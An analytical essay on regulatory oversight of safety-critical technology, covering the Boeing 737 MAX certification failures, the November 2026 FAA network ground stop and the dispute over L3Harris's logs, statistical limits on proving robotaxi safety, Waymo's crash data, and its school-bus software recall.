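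MCAS had originally been much weaker. Boeing designed it for a high-speed manoeuvre that airline pilots almost never fly. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could tilt the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that. Engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because a control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, and they dropped the g-force condition because a slow stall does not produce high g-forces. Each change had a sensible reason, but together they gave MCAS about four times its original authority and allowed a single vane to trigger it.

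Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and counter it within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption with the stabiliser movement alone. A failed vane also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews in the crashes had to diagnose the fault amid several alarms. According to an investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing knew from a simulator session in 2012 that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

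### What pilots and FAA staff were not told

The flight manual that Boeing gave most airlines did not explain MCAS, so the Lion Air pilots were fighting a function they had no reason to know existed. Boeing had a commercial reason to leave it out. An FAA group decides how much training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft, and Boeing wanted it to accept a short computer course for pilots who already flew the older 737. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

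In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual. The group agreed because it believed that MCAS worked only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS's extension to low speeds. Prosecutors charged one of the two, whose lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The settlement also records that other Boeing employees had described the extension to the FAA staff responsible for judging the design. The FAA therefore had the information, but it had not reached the people who decided what pilots would learn.

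Most MAX pilots also had no working warning that the two vanes disagreed. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but a software error meant that it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

The FAA knew the risk when it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018, its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The Ethiopian crash happened three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after China, the European Union and many other authorities had done so.

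### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

The FAA has delegated inspections to private persons for most of its history. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit of its own employees decides on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. Boeing pays these employees, and at the time of the MAX it also selected them, whereas the FAA had previously appointed individual engineers itself. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 employees.

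For a new design, Boeing submits certification plans, each setting out how it will show that one part of the aircraft complies. The FAA decides which plans to examine itself and which to delegate to the Boeing unit. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 plans for the MAX, and 79 of 91 by late 2016.

After the crashes, the FAA invited NASA and nine foreign aviation regulators to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review of October 2019 found that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Descriptions of it were scattered across the documents, and Boeing did not always carry changes in one over to the others. FAA staff therefore knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's planned tests were adequate. The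 reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and thought the FAA office overseeing them had too few experienced staff.

The House committee's final report, which its Democratic majority published in September 2020, was harsher. It blamed faulty engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. One Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether a single vane failure could trigger MCAS, but the design went ahead. The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of employees acting for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In two other disputes, over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the larger 787, FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Even on these questions, which the FAA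 had kept for itself, the specialists had the expertise and information but lacked the authority to prevail.

### The case for delegation

In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Even with that money, the FAA could hardly hire away from Boeing everyone who designed a new flight-control system. A committee of outside experts appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective and had helped to make American aviation very safe. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, US airlines had gone more than nine years without a major fatal accident. Congress had wanted more delegation, and a law that pushed the FAA to make fuller use of it took effect three weeks before that crash.

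The safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks, because it reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control as well as certification, and both MAX crashes happened to foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had approved. Still, the record makes it hard to believe that delegation is reckless in general. Most of what Boeing employees approve for the FAA is small changes to familiar designs, where mistakes are fairly easy to notice. A regulator most needs its own view in cases like MCAS, a new function that grew late in development, under a deadline.

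The FAA also probably would not have caught the problem just by reviewing the paperwork itself. An FAA engineer who read a document describing a 0.6-degree MCAS would have been reassured about a different system from the one on the aircraft. Something similar happened later with manufacturing. From late 2019, FAA inspectors, not Boeing's, issued the airworthiness certificate that every finished MAX needs before delivery. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. An inspector of the finished aircraft would not have seen that the bolts were missing, because they belonged behind an interior wall.

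Congress addressed both the FAA's lack of information and the pressure on the company employees who act for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. The FAA must review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features, including how pilots will react, before it delegates their certification. It also approves each employee who acts for it, and the law protects their right to talk to the agency directly. The FAA had let the MAX fly again a month earlier, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both vanes, act only once for each high reading, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could counter by pulling back.

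An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit so that managers had fewer chances to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. The FAA nonetheless renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in 2025. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Boeing therefore entered 2026 with its delegated authority largely intact. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that he had confidence in the agency's oversight of Boeing, but he offered no measurements to support that judgement (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, Administrator, Federal Aviation Administration*).

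### Thirteen November 2026

The FAA regulates Boeing, but it is a customer of L3Harris, which owns and operates the telecommunications network. The FAA is an operator here because it runs air traffic control over that network, so its checks on the network are not strictly external.

L3Harris was replacing the network's copper lines with optical fibre. At each site it installed a device from Juniper Networks, owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), to translate between old and new equipment. Bedford gave Congress the fullest account of what went wrong, which was reported in Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* and by other outlets. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He came back on 13 November and again had trouble, because the primary fibre line had a fault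 he did not know about and the device could not configure itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", in Bedford's words, and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line.

The network received about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Modern equipment should handle that rate, but many of the network's routers dated from 2001 and, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026), should have gone out of service in 2006. They became unstable, and so did the radar and radio signals that passed through them. In Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced the equipment three weeks earlier, a device of the new model also began flooding the network. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic had intermittent trouble with their main and backup lines, as did those at several facilities that handle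 traffic near airports.

The trouble began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* puts the order to stop departures at 3:54, which may be why some accounts say the stop lasted four hours and others nearly five. L3Harris blocked data traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and the network stabilized. Departures resumed at 8:15. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, MeriTalk reported from FAA figures, and more than 18,000 over three days, though the stop did not cause all of them.

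About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* explains that controllers could still guide them because some radio frequencies and radar feeds had kept working. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that people can shut down from those they have to stabilise, and the response involved both. Aircraft at the gate could wait, and holding them there kept the number in flight from growing, but those already in the air needed a service that kept running. Measured by deaths, the system failed safely, which fairly counts in the FAA's favour. However, this depended on the flood leaving some channels usable, and nobody has published an analysis of how close those channels came to failing.

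L3Harris had scheduled the work for a Friday afternoon. Asked why, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that his department had thought of El Dorado as a remote site whose problems would hardly affect the national airspace, and he conceded that this was wrong.

The FAA had switched on SMART, a new AI system, across the country three days before the failure, and people asked whether the two were connected. SMART combines weather, schedule and traffic data and recommends adjustments, but people make the decisions, so it is not autonomous in the sense used here. House Democrats had already asked for an audit of it in October. The FAA and the company that designed SMART both said it did not cause the ground stop, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*. Both had an interest in saying so, but the network recovered once L3Harris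 blocked two radio and radar sites unrelated to SMART, and none of the parties now blaming one another has blamed AI.

### Sixty-eight installations without trouble

The FAA had tested the device for a year before installations began, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*, and Duffy said it had "worked well" 68 times. L3Harris cites similar upgrades at thousands of sites, but that figure covers many years of its upgrade work, and only Duffy's figure is specific to this device.

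Sixty-eight installations without a flood is a short record for a programme of this size. L3Harris told senators that it planned to convert 3,648 routers, had installed 400 of the new devices and had 69 in operation. If one installation in a hundred set off a flood, there would be about an even chance of 68 in a row without one, and the whole programme would produce about 36 floods. This calculation assumes that all sites are alike, but they were not if Bedford is right about the faulty fibre line. A year of testing on sound lines would not have shown what happens on a damaged one. The 68 also seem to include the Amarillo device, which ran for three weeks before it added to the flood.

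The FAA paused further installations, and L3Harris and the FAA turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 devices already in service. iTnews' *US Federal Aviation Administration pauses Juniper router deployment* reported that thirteen Democratic senators asked the agency to resume only after better operational testing, independent validation, proof that backups take over when a device fails, and a way to undo an installation. The last request is directly relevant to El Dorado, where the technician continued the installation despite having trouble with it.

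### Four explanations of one flood

L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent change from copper to fibre had made this worse, and that it had asked the manufacturer to modify its software. HPE replied the next day that nobody had asked it to update anything, and maintained that the device had worked as the installer configured it. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* describes an interview in which HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, had said that the device was not a router and that someone had enabled a feature for sending data to many recipients at once, which the device did not need for its job.

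Bedford blamed a bad installation on a faulty line, but also cited "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. A day later, Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris had misconfigured the device, creating a data loop. "This was our vendor's error," he said, describing the device itself as sound, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

Many of these explanations are compatible. A damaged line could have kept the device from configuring itself, an unnecessary broadcasting feature could have spread the result, and 25-year-old routers could have failed under a load that newer ones would have handled. The companies disagree mainly about which of these to call the cause, and each prefers one for which another company would pay. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told reporters that because a lawsuit was coming,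 it was in nobody's interest to say what had really happened.

Some of the disagreement is factual, though, and the public evidence does not settle it. Incompatibility alone does not explain why dozens of identical devices had run beside the old routers without trouble. The broken fibre line explains why El Dorado was different, but not why Amarillo began flooding the network too. The public evidence also does not establish whether L3Harris asked HPE for a software change. Even the FAA's analysis was preliminary when Bedford presented it, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

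### Whose logs?

On 2 December Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris had refused to hand over its logs of the failure. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris answered that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had begun reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November, the day after the failure.

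Both statements could be true, because the FAA could be allowed to read the records on the company's premises without having a copy. With a copy, it could run its own analysis, show the logs to HPE or another expert, and recheck them when a new theory came up. The contract might specify which kind of access the FAA has paid for. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked Duffy whether it did, and he said he had not seen the exact language, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?*, which cites the news site Mediaite. Bedford told reporters that the FAA had also been unable to interview the technician. Engineers and FAA staff were examining the equipment at an L3Harris laboratory in Florida. Three weeks after the failure, the FAA still depended on the company under suspicion for the logs, the laboratory and the main witness.

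That day Duffy asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris had managed the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company. In his letter, he asked whether L3Harris had broken its contract, misrepresented important information or submitted false claims, according to UA.News' *US transport secretary seeks L3Harris probe after flight halt*, which cited The Hill. L3Harris said it welcomed the review. The inspector general did not build the network, does not run it and can subpoena documents, so the dispute over access should matter less to this investigation than it did to the FAA. But inspectors general generally cannot force a private company's employees to testify.

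Duffy accepted that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better, and said it might bring in another company, such as AT&T, Verizon or Lumen, to watch the network. He also wants these companies to run a replacement for the L3Harris network, which he was asking Congress to fund. Any of them would be independent of L3Harris and probably expert enough, but a company that hopes to replace L3Harris has a reason to find fault with it. Duffy had an interest of his own, since he had nearly doubled his funding request to $50 billion after the failure.

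The complaint about monitoring is old. In November 2009, when the company was still called Harris, the same network failed for four hours during an upgrade, and controllers had to handle flight plans by hand. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA accepts FTI outage review panel recommendations* (2010) reports that a review panel found a series of errors in maintenance and monitoring. The panel recommended automated tools for configuration changes and an end-to-end view of the network, and the FAA accepted. eWEEK's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* reported that the union of the FAA's own technicians said they would have fixed the fault hours sooner, though the union had an interest in making that argument. After a five-hour stop at the two main Dallas airports in September 2025, the FAA faulted L3Harris for not making sure that backups worked, according to CBS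 News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. In December 2026 Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris's equipment for monitoring the network was wholly insufficient. If he is right, the audit will have to establish what happened to the recommendations the FAA accepted in 2010, and whether anyone at the agency checked.

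## How many miles would show that a robotaxi is safe

Duffy cited 68 router installations without trouble as evidence that the device worked. A short calculation shows how much such a run of successes can rule out, and it also applies to robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver. Robotaxis depend on machine learning for much of their driving, and engineers cannot prove such software correct as they might a simpler program, so evidence from the road matters more. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs about 4,000 of these cars in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

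### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If p were above 3/n, the car would therefore complete n miles without a fatal crash less than one time in twenty. So after n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate is about 3/n per mile.

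For the routers, the limit is 3/68, or about 4.4%, which is one flood in every 23 installations. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, L3Harris would have needed about 3,000 installations without a flood, which was most of its planned programme.

The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test by luck at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is safe. The result applies to future driving only if the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later.

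### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this bound to road deaths in *Driving to safety*, a RAND study. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death before anyone could claim, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

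Fleets have grown since then. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50.7 million more than it had reported for the end of March. That is roughly 3.9 million miles a week, and at this pace the fleet would drive 275 million miles in about 70 weeks. A single death in that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles and add 41 weeks.

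Stronger claims need far more driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles to show that a fleet with some fatal crashes is 20% safer than human drivers. Waymo's current fleet would need more than 24 years to drive that far.

Waymo's total is already close to 275 million miles, but that does not mean it has passed the test. Its published rates combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show whether anyone died over those miles. The rates also pool every version of the software, and an update can introduce a fault that earlier versions did not have.

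Suppose Waymo replaced the driving software every four weeks and only miles on the current version counted. Each version would drive about 16 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles, nearly 18 times the human rate. Ignoring all earlier miles is too strict, because much of the software presumably carries over from one version to the next, but counting them in full is too lenient.

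### Failure rates beyond testing

Road death rates are comparatively easy to test. For the most critical aircraft systems, engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate. Under the zero-failure bound, confirming it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 86 years with 4,000 machines running day and night. At 25 miles per hour, human driving causes one death in about 3.7 million hours, a rate that would take about 270 times fewer hours to test.

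Butler and Finelli also considered a common workaround, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the versions vote on each decision. If the versions fail independently, they will almost never fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often the versions fail together would again take an impossible number of hours of testing.

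Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely, then after n hours without a failure, the probability of another m hours without one is n/(n + m). When m equals n, this is one half, so a fleet that had driven 275 million miles without a death would have only an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. For a 95% chance of getting through a future period without a failure, the failure-free run has to be 19 times as long as that period.

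However, another standard way to express ignorance, the Jeffreys prior, gives a probability of about 71% instead of 50% in the same situation. When the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on what the assessor assumed at the start.

### What engineers knew before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before it goes on the road, but seldom enough to state how probable every possible failure rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to autonomous vehicles, requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate." Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test miles.

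In this example, the least favourable distribution puts the 90% on a car that only just meets the goal. It puts the other 10% on a car barely worse than a human driver, because crashes would soon expose a much worse one. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The odds therefore have to slightly more than double, which takes 69 million clean miles, or about 18 weeks at Waymo's pace. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million clean miles.

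The required mileage is lower than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles only because the assessor starts with 90% confidence, so that 90% has to be reasonable. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on simulations and on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These systems don't use machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Most of this evidence belongs to the manufacturer. A regulator who accepts the 90% on the company's word is replacing about 200 million miles of road evidence with documents that outsiders may never see.

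Once people have died, the method also requires many more miles than Kalra and Paddock's approach. To support the claim that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires nearly 79 billion miles, while theirs requires 5 billion. No number of miles without a death can support a claim stronger than the goal the assessor started with. The basic version assumes that miles are independent, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to cases where one failure changes the chance of the next.

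With conservative Bayesian inference, how far the old version's miles count toward a software update depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles of its own, or five weeks of driving at Waymo's pace. At 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had a direct reason to think the old version very safe but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. The same figures apply when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

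### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, and the evidence on them is considerably better. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out human crashes on freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them are not reported to the police.

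Waymo employees have published earlier comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal. The largest, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Other researchers examined the method during peer review, but the company still did the analysis.

The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. In their preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 that companies had to report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Many were scrapes that a human driver would not have reported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads under automated control. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would, or might,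 have called the police about 22% of the crashes, including 64 involving Waymo cars without a human driver.

| Analysis | Miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| | | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85% |
| | | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Company, peer-reviewed, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 87–99% |
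| | | Airbag deployed in such a collision | 91% | 76–98% |
| Independent preprint, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Any crash a person would report to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| | | Nonfatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

The intervals for the company's newest figures are approximate and slightly too narrow, because they are calculated from its crash counts and ignore uncertainty in the human rates. The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the report. If three of the unknown cases were serious, Waymo's rate would double, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

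The ratio of Waymo's injury crash rate to that of human drivers is almost the same in the IIHS and Waymo analyses, even though they count injuries differently. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, who left out minor complaints and did not adjust for unreported human crashes, found 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo's way of counting injuries is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between its cars and human drivers.

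Results vary by city and by type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the Waymo rate was slightly higher than the human one, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo cars rarely ran into the vehicle in front. Other drivers hit them from behind at 60% of the human rate, though the interval (35% to 103%) just includes no difference. The evidence on cyclists is mixed. Waymo's newest data show 86% fewer injury crashes with them, whereas Teoh and colleagues found a rate slightly above the human one. Their data included only three such crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

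### Why injuries settle sooner than deaths

A comparison is statistically significant when the number of crashes differs from the expected number by more than chance would plausibly produce, so the expected number matters more than the miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, examined Waymo's first 7.14 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had only a handful. If a fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of it having five or fewer injury crashes over that distance would be less than one in ten thousand, so a small fleet was enough to show a difference.

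Over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers would have been in about 75 injury crashes but only about 1.1 fatal ones. Waymo's cars were in 14 injury crashes and no fatal ones. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to run a separate statistical test on deaths.

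Large reductions in injuries make a reduction in deaths likely, especially since serious injuries have fallen even more than minor ones. This inference could be wrong if robotaxis were prone to an unusual kind of crash that killed people but seldom caused lesser injuries. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a test can show that the software avoids human mistakes, but it can't reveal crashes that only a robotaxi would cause, because the sample contains none.

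### Which human driver, on which roads?

Critics object that the average human driver is a poor standard, as Streetsblog USA does in the title of *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It also includes old cars, and some critics quoted by Infobae think the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works.

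An insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly answers the objection about old cars. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. But even if careful drivers had injury crashes at half the average rate, their rate would still be nearly three times Waymo's.

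The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare robotaxis with the driving they would replace, which may be closer to that of professional taxi drivers than to that of the average driver. A court deciding whether a car drove acceptably may want to know what a careful person would have done. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect autonomous cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. This is a fair argument against demanding perfection, but it does not show that the average human driver is good enough.

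The comparison may also favour Waymo because its cars drove on easier roads. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. These are shares of crashes, not miles, so they make this plausible but do not prove it. Both analyses exclude freeways, and neither has data from heavy snow.

Waymo replies that it weights its benchmark to match where its cars drive, which includes the busiest districts, where human drivers crash more. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area, give 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and the weighting probably explains most of the rest. The weighting seems reasonable, but someone who distrusts it can use the lower benchmark and the stricter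 IIHS count of Waymo's own crashes and still find a reduction of about 76% in San Francisco, instead of 90%.

Some of the benefit arises because about half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. But crashes without injuries were also 63% less frequent than for human drivers, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty cars therefore cannot account for most of the difference.

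### Data from the company under test

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies publish little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. Even the IIHS study depended on Waymo for the miles and on the companies for descriptions of the crashes. Nearly all the descriptions had parts blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely.

Only a very large error would reverse the main result, though. To hide an injury rate equal to that of human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles about fivefold or leave out four in every five crashes. NHTSA can investigate missing reports, and anyone can download the list of crashes and match it against the regulator's records. The researchers assumed that nobody had concealed a fatal crash, because journalists would have noticed one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check that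 doesn't need mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. It cannot show how often cars crash, but its results are consistent with the reductions that Waymo reported for collisions at intersections and crashes involving only one vehicle.

Independent checks may not keep up with the fleet. Three people cannot go on reading every crash description as the number of robotaxis grows, and the IIHS study's data end 18 months before Waymo's newest figures. David Harkey, the institute's president, welcomed the results but said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month, place and mode of operation. The agency stopped requiring reports of the most trivial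 contacts in June 2025, which should make checking easier.

### Faults that a good average hides

Every robotaxi running the same software has the same faults, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. Suppose a fault always causes an injury crash in a situation that a car meets once in 10 million miles. Waymo's injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, which would be 80% below the human rate instead of 82%. That change is within the margin of error, so the average would not reveal that the cars crash every time they meet this situation. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such unusual cases.

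A fault too rare to affect the average injures few people only while the situation that triggers it stays rare. A storm or a power cut could put hundreds of cars into that situation on the same evening, and they may all fail together. The assumption that miles are independent would then be wrong when many people could be hurt at once. Moving the fleet to a city where the situation is common would also increase the number of failures, but more slowly.

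Waymo says that it uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough before launching it, and uses crash statistics afterwards to check that this process works. The statistics are a reasonable check on faults that cause many crashes. They are much less useful for the faults behind some of Waymo's recalls, in which cars illegally passed stopped school buses or drove into closed construction zones, because these errors only affect the crash rate when they lead to a crash.

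## Robotaxi recalls: checking a software fix from outside

Waymo has reported no collisions from its cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and a local television station drew attention to the problem. In September 2025, WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast a video of a driverless Waymo car going around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped beside the bus, then crossed in front of it and drove down its left side, past the extended stop arm, near children who were getting off. NHTSA officials thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

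The school district in Austin, Texas, installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch motorists who passed illegally. After the Atlanta case, its staff reviewed the footage and found Waymo cars among the violators. None of the bus drivers had reported them, a district official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the district had counted 19 Waymo violations since August, about 1.5 a week.

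This was an external check that didn't need Waymo's data. But it was possible only because the district already had cameras for another purpose.

### A car that moved out of the way

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dated 10 December, gives Waymo's explanation of the cause. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Its software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then prioritised clearing the way over standing still, and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

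The feature for clearing the way was older, but it caused this behaviour only after engineers changed the predictions it used, so a test of either part alone could have missed the fault. Such prediction generally relies on machine learning, though Waymo did not say whether the part it changed did.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The fix made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the way. Waymo reported "successful validation" of the fix but did not describe the tests.

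Waymo owned all 3,067 affected vehicles and had already updated them when it filed the recall, so nobody had to bring a car to a garage. US law still requires a notice when a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explained after an earlier software recall. On 24 November 2025 the head of NHTSA's defects office had asked Waymo whether it planned to file such a notice (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Outsiders benefited mainly because Waymo had to publish a cause and the date by which it considered the defect fixed.

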